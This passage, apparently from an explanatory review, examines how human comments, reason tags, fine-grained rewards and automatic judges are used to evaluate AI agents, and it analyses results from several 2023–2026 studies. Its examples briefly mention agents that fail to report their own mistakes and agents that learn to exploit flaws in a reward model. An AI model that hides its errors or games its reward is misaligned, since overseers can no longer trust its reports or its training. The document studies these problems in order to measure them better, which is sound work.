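All these methods start from what people wrote, but a fault can be present even if no one mentions it. The judge may not have noticed it, may have thought it too minor to mention, or may have stopped writing after describing something worse. Yoshida and colleagues' test doesn't address this problem, because the program is always told which passage the reviewer commented on. It has to predict what the reviewer said there, but not whether the reviewer would comment at all.

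A fault can appear in more comments without becoming more common, because people may not mention it when they have a worse one to complain about. Suppose an agent fails to report its mistakes in 40 of every 100 runs, but only 10 comments mention this because most people complain that the agent keeps crashing. After the developer fixes the crashes, 20 comments mention the unreported mistakes. The problem seems to have doubled, but it is as common as before.

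*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) labels the messages that users send after a coding agent finishes, for example as corrections, signs of frustration or requests to undo the work. If a user sends no message, the labels are undefined, which sensibly avoids counting that user as satisfied. But if a user writes only to complain about a missing file, they are still labeled as not having asked to undo the work, even though they may have wanted it undone.

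The safest remedy is to ask judges about a fault directly. Comments are good for discovering that unreported mistakes are a problem, and a factual question on the next form ("Did the agent tell you about every mistake it made?") can then measure how common they are. Asking a sample of judges this question after they have written their comments would also show how often people leave out a fault they had noticed. It would not reveal faults they had missed, so someone has to check the run to find those.

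### Personal styles of explanation

People also differ in how they write, whatever they are judging. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations by four people who had judged the same pairs of sentences, for example on whether one follows from the other. One person wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used "I" and words such as "might".

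To test how distinctive these habits were, the researchers trained a program to identify which of the four people had written an explanation. Given one judgment and its explanation, it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given 50 judgments and explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy reflects each person's tendency to choose certain answers, since the program also saw the judgments. But the author of a single explanation could be identified 50% of the time from features of the writing alone, such as length and use of negatives.

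These were short explanations by eight people at most across two datasets, and nobody has repeated the test with agents' runs. If judges of agents have similar habits, a comparison could go wrong when different people judge different agents. Suppose one judge writes three sentences about every run and another writes one. If the first judge reviews most of an agent's runs, the comments on that agent will mention more aspects, and probably more complaints, even if both judges think equally well of it. Word rules may also miss more of the complaints from a judge who writes "I might have skimmed some of this" than from one who writes "too long".

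Assigning runs to judges at random makes it unlikely that one agent gets all the judges who write long comments. If each judge sees every agent, a developer can also compare the agents within each judge's comments, so that a judge's habit of writing at length affects every agent alike.

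## Tests of whether the extra detail improves learned rewards and automatic judges

If sub-scores and reasons contain information that verdicts lack, a program trained on sub-scores, reasons and verdicts should predict people's choices more accurately than one trained on verdicts alone, or train agents whose behaviour people prefer. A fair test also has to account for the time annotators spend on reasons, which they could have spent on more verdicts.

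Most of these tests use a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices how to score new behaviour. As the agent practises, training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly. Mistakes in the reward model are serious because an agent can learn to exploit them.

### Reason tags for a robot's route

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to cross rough ground to a goal without hitting obstacles. Their method has four steps:

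1. A person watches two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, picks the better one, and ticks reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset has 350 of these comparisons, 90% of them for training and the rest for checking.
2. A small neural network takes measurements from each moment of a drive, such as the distance to the goal, and turns them into an internal description and then a reward. The drive's score is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less.
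3. A second output of the same network uses the average internal description to predict which reasons the person ticked for the better drive.
4. The researchers freeze the network, multiply its reward by 0.1 or 0.2, and add it to an ordinary task reward for making progress and avoiding collisions. The robot trains on the total.

The network learns by minimising a combined loss:

loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation loss

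The preference loss is high when the Bradley–Terry formula gives the person's choice a low probability. The reason loss is high when the predicted tags differ from the ones the person ticked. The regularisation loss sums the squared rewards and the squared changes in reward from one moment to the next, which discourages extreme or abruptly changing rewards.

Reason tags affect the reward only indirectly. To predict "safe clearance", the network has to represent the distance to obstacles internally, and it can then use that information to compute the reward. But the reason loss doesn't require the network to give safer drives a higher reward.

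Nayak and colleagues trained four versions of the reward model, leaving out one or both of the extra losses in three of them. Three annotators then compared the resulting drives in matched pairs without knowing which version produced each drive.

| Reward model trained on | Blind preference, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.1 | Blind preference, weight 0.2 | Success, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
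| Verdicts only | 33.1% | 66.7% | 23.1% | 65.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 65.4% | 73.3% | 66.6% | 68.3% |
| Verdicts, regularised | 68.3% | 75.0% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| Verdicts and reasons, regularised | 67.2% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

Adding reason tags to verdicts roughly doubled the blind preference score at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one. These gains are much larger than the differences between annotators. But regularisation alone, which takes no annotator time, did at least as well at both weights, and adding reason tags to it did not raise the blind preference score further.

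### Why the value of the reasons is still unproven

Reasons and regularisation may have helped in the same way, by reducing overfitting. A verdict only indicates which drive should have the higher total reward, and countless sets of moment-by-moment rewards would produce that result. Some of them contain large spikes that reflect chance patterns in the 315 training comparisons, and a robot trained on such a reward will learn to seek out the spikes. Regularisation flattens them. Training a network to predict something else as well, such as reasons, can also keep it from fitting chance patterns, even if the extra predictions are of little use.

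The tags may therefore have helped because they gave the network information about safety and smoothness, or because they gave it a second task. An experiment could test this by shuffling the tags, so that each comparison keeps its own verdict but gets the tags from another comparison. If shuffled tags helped as much as real ones, the benefit would not come from their content.

The verdicts-only version was also a weak baseline. A robot trained with no human reward reached the goal in 67.5% of attempts, slightly more often than either verdicts-only robot. Doubling the weight on the verdicts-only reward lowered the robot's blind preference score by ten points, as one would expect if the reward was faulty. Outperforming this baseline shows that the tags fixed some problem with the reward, but a developer would normally try regularisation before adding tags.

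The robot trained with reasons and regularisation kept furthest from obstacles at both weights, which favours the reasons. But the gains in successful drives could easily be due to chance. The published averages and spreads fit two training runs of 30 attempts each, which would mean that tags raised successful drives from 40 to 44 out of 60 at the lower weight and from 39 to 41 at the higher one.

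With three annotators, the preference for these drives can't be put down to one person's taste, but a new training run might not produce drives people liked as much. Nayak and colleagues also don't report how long the tags took to collect. If ticking reasons added a third to the time per comparison, a fair baseline would be a model trained on about 467 verdicts without reasons, since those would take the same time to collect.

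### Separate rewards for each kind of error

An earlier experiment comes closer to equal annotation time, though it involved written answers, not agents. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to answer questions from supplied passages. For one task, workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text and wrong or unsupported facts, and noted missing information. For the other, the same group compared four answers to each question in pairs instead of marking errors. Both tasks took about six minutes per question.

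Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on the marked errors. One scored each part of a sentence for relevance, one scored each sentence for factual accuracy, and one scored the whole answer for completeness. They trained a single model of overall preference on the comparisons. They then trained the language model once with the three rewards and once with the overall reward, and had people judge 200 answers from each version.

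| Question put to the judges | Separate rewards better | Tie | Overall reward better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more complete? | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Which answer is better overall? | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The completeness result is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers from the model trained on separate rewards also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. But the separate rewards targeted these qualities, so the improvements mainly show that the training worked. The overall verdict is a better test of whether the detail helped satisfy people, and the margin there was 61 answers to 49. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a margin at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

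The reward models' accuracy is some evidence that narrower questions are easier to learn from. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the overall preference model matched people's preference in only 57.2%. Wu and colleagues also found that workers agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better. They attribute both results to the vagueness of overall judgments.

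The separate rewards differed from the overall reward in timing as well as content, because the language model received them after each sentence or part of a sentence instead of once at the end. Wu and colleagues tested timing separately on another task, reducing toxic language. They applied the same automatic toxicity scorer either to the finished text or after every sentence. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.130 with one score at the end and 0.081 with a score after each sentence, although no person had supplied extra information. Some of the gain in question answering may therefore come from feedback that locates errors, as step annotations do, and not from having separate criteria.

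Separate rewards let a developer change their weights without collecting new judgments, whether or not they outperform a single overall reward. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became more relevant and about a third shorter, but less complete and less accurate. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. An overall reward fixes the trade-off between relevance and completeness, so a developer whose users want shorter answers would have to collect new judgments.

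### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, extract more information from a reason by also using what the person leaves out. Suppose someone chooses between two flights that differ in price, number of stops and airline, and says that only the number of stops mattered. Their program infers that price and airline were irrelevant. It then creates new training examples by swapping the flights' prices, airlines, or both, while keeping the same winner.

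If two options differ on six features and the person names one, there are 31 ways to swap one or more of the other five, so one answer can yield 31 extra comparisons. This helps explain why the method's advantage was greatest when few features mattered.

In simulations, Peng and colleagues compared four kinds of answer about imaginary mushrooms with six features:

- an overall choice;
- an overall choice plus a choice on every feature;
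- an overall choice plus a description of which features mattered;
- all three.

The program needed the fewest examples to learn the true preferences when it had all three kinds of information, and the most when it had only overall choices. The simulated judges always knew and reported the right reasons, so the result shows how useful accurate reasons could be. Peng and colleagues also tried real descriptions of flight preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", and used GPT-4 to convert them into a list of relevant features. The advantage over choices alone remained.

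They then recruited 36 people to judge 30 pairs of mushrooms each, with 12 people giving each of three kinds of answer. The full set of questions again worked best. However, the researchers had told participants how to calculate a mushroom's value, so everyone knew the correct reasons before starting. The experiment therefore tested whether people can pass on reasons they already know, not whether they know their own reasons, which the experiments on stockings and swapped AI responses put in doubt.

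Peng and colleagues also measured effort. People who chose between mushrooms and also compared every feature took longer and found the task more frustrating than people who only chose. People who did both and also described the relevant features did not take significantly longer than those who only chose. The extra work probably did take time, but with only 12 people per group, a few fast workers could hide the difference.

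Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant is also risky outside a controlled task. Someone may choose a cheap direct flight over an expensive one with a stop and write only "it's direct". The program would swap the prices and still record the direct flight as the person's choice, even if the low price had mattered too. People who judge agents often leave out some of their reasons, so this method could teach a reward model preferences that nobody has. Swapping features is also much harder for agents' runs than for mushrooms. Exchanging two prices is simple, but giving run A the caution of run B would mean rewriting its actions and their results.

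### Learning directly from written feedback

A justification can contain more than a list of features. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes three kinds of feedback: evaluations, instructions and descriptions. An instruction such as "You should have carried over the tens term" shows a learner what to do differently, which a low mark for arithmetic does not.

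*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), by Angelica Chen, Jérémy Scheurer and others, uses such feedback without first turning it into scores. According to the survey, the model revises its answers in response to people's comments and is then trained on the revisions. In related systems that Wu and colleagues describe, a reward model picks the best of several revisions before training.

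For the flight agent, a person might write, "Check which booking you have open before you cancel anything." The agent would retry the task with that advice, and a successful retry would become training data. This uses the comment's content much more directly than Nayak and colleagues' reason loss does.

To measure what the comments add, a researcher would need a control in which the model revises its work the same number of times without them. Models can often improve a draft when just asked to try again, and training on good second attempts may help regardless of what prompted them. AutoLibra's training experiment also lacked a control without human comments.

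### Checking automatic judges one criterion at a time

Automatic judges often score runs on several criteria, and a developer needs to know whether each score can be trusted. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) proposes a way to test this without collecting human ratings for every new agent. The method runs the same agent twice on a customer-service task, with different hidden instructions for a criterion such as friendliness. One instruction might tell the agent to be warm, and the other to be cold. The run with the better instruction gets the label "better".

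An agent may not follow its instructions, so two language models compare each pair of runs without seeing those instructions. If either model's choice differs from the label, the program discards the pair and tries again, up to twice. Chang and colleagues started with 1,125 combinations of task and criterion in four areas (airline, banking, retail and telecom) and ended with 1,000 pairs, at a cost of $23.63.

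Six people checked the labels on 150 pairs from the first attempt, in two groups of three that each judged 75 pairs by majority vote. The labels matched the majority on 73.3% of all the pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 pairs that survived both filters. The filters removed the other 46 pairs, including 22 whose labels matched the majority, and did not correct any labels.

Chang and colleagues then tested 25 automatic judges on the 1,000 pairs. Each judge scored one run at a time from 0 to 1, and counted as right about a pair if it gave the "better" run the higher score.

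| Criterion | Labels matching people, before filters | Labels matching people, after filters | Average accuracy, 25 judges | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 90% | 93% | 79.5% | 69% | 95% |
| Task resolution | 68% | 78% | 67.9% | 77% | 54% |
| Communication clarity | 62% | 81% | 62.0% | 64% | 57% |
| All three | 73% | 85% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 69.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 3.7 Flash are almost equally accurate overall but have different strengths. Gemini is excellent at recognising the friendlier agent but little better than chance at recognising the one that solved the customer's problem. A developer who saw only the bottom row might use Gemini to judge whether problems were solved, which is the task it does worst.

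Gemini did poorly partly because it gave both runs the same score in 23.4% of pairs, and Chang and colleagues count every tie as an error. Across the 25 judges, the share of ties has a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, partly because of this rule. The least accurate judge, a small model called Qwen3-4B, got 36.8% of pairs right and tied on 56.9%. When it gave different scores, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 89% for the best judge, Claude Opus 5, though it may have given different scores only on the easy pairs. Still, many poor results seem to come from judges that use too few distinct scores, which a developer might fix by asking for a finer scale.

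The human check supports the labels only moderately. All six annotators worked at the same company as Chang and colleagues. Krippendorff's alpha among them was just 0.35, and they were unanimous on about half of the pairs. If the labels differ from the human majority in 15% of pairs, a judge that always agreed with that majority would score about 85%, which is what Claude Opus 5 scored. Small differences between the best judges therefore don't show which judge agrees more with people.

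Hidden instructions that made the agent clearer also raised the benchmark's own measure of task success by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two-thirds of the rise from instructions to resolve the task better. Instructions about friendliness had no detectable effect on task success. A judge that looked only at success would therefore get some of the clarity pairs right. Asking the judges to score friendliness on those pairs would show whether their scores have a halo effect of their own.

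### Scores that separate a good decision from good reasoning

An automatic judge's separate scores can agree more closely with human scores when the criterion is concrete. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on moderation cases in which the deciding evidence was on a page they had to find. For example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent checked the order history. An automatic judge compared each agent's stated reasoning with the known facts and the correct decision. On 100 examples, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.92. A separate rule scored the decision and matched human judgment 94% of the time.

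The reasoning and decision scores ranked the models differently. On the Wikipedia cases, Mistral Large tied for the best reasoning score of eight models but made the worst decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best decisions but had the second-lowest reasoning score. The sample had only 115 tasks across three kinds of website, so the exact order could change. Even so, the decision score alone would not show when an agent had decided correctly without finding the evidence.

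*Mind2Web 2* (2025) breaks the judgment into much smaller pieces. Its automatic judges check answers from web-research agents against a tree of yes-or-no criteria, with 50 nodes on average. If a critical criterion fails, the part of the answer above it in the tree scores 0. Otherwise, that part's score is the average of the remaining criteria. Human evaluators found the judges correct 99% of the time. Most of the criteria are factual, such as whether a cited page supports a price, so this accuracy is little evidence of how well an automatic judge can assess tact or clarity.

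Unlike a plain average of sub-scores, a tree like this could treat cancelling a family holiday as worse than any number of wasted steps, by making "leaves other bookings alone" critical. But the designer has to decide in advance to make it critical.

### A correlation of 0.90 with a different winner

Researchers often use a single correlation to summarise how well automatic scores agree with human scores. *WorldOlympiad 2.0* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for five systems that generate videos predicting what will happen when a robot carries out a task. Ten people rated the videos on three tracks: whether objects obeyed physics, whether the scene kept a consistent shape, and whether the robot interacted with objects as instructed. An automatic evaluation scored the same tracks.

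| System | Human score | Human rank | Automatic score | Automatic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 0.608 | 1 | 0.519 | 2 |
| GR00T | 0.595 | 2 | 0.643 | 1 |
| Long-WAM | 0.512 | 3 | 0.496 | 3 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.487 | 4 | 0.454 | 4 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.435 | 5 | 0.439 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation depends on d, the difference between a system's two ranks, and n, the number of systems:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.90

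The automatic evaluation reverses the human raters' order of the top two systems. Each differs by one rank, so the sum of d² is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.90. Swapping the bottom two instead would also give 0.90. This automatic evaluation correctly identifies the weakest system, but a developer using it to pick the best would choose a different system than the human raters did.

The three automatic track scores don't explain the reversal, because GR00T beats LingBot-VA on all of them. No change in the weights of the tracks could put LingBot-VA first. The explanation has to come from the finer scores within each track:

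| Automatic sub-score | LingBot-VA | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Camera movement matches the reference | 0.556 | 0.903 |
| Overall interaction | 0.546 | 0.736 |
| Smooth transitions between segments | 0.549 | 0.208 |
| Object follows the right path | 0.246 | 0.239 |
| Object moves at the right speed and direction | 0.159 | 0.146 |

Wang and colleagues argue that GR00T's pauses and drifting movements counted against it more in people's judgments than in the automatic evaluation. Only the transition score supports this strongly, since GR00T and LingBot-VA are nearly equal on path and speed. Transitions make up at most about 8% of the automatic total. In a weighted average of that total and the transition score, LingBot-VA would take the lead once the transition score had about 27% of the weight, so the ranking could change without people having an extreme preference for smoothness.

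Other explanations are possible. The human scores of the top two differ by only 0.013, so different raters might have reversed their order. The two systems also performed different tasks, because LingBot-VA controls two robot arms and GR00T controls one. LingBot-VA, Long-WAM and Fast-WAM performed the same tasks, and people and the automatic evaluation ranked those three in the same order.

The raters' scores on the three tracks are a more direct check than the automatic sub-scores. If pauses explain the result, raters should have marked GR00T down mainly on interaction, not on physics or the shape of the scene. A further test would be to cut the pauses from GR00T's videos and ask new raters to score both versions.
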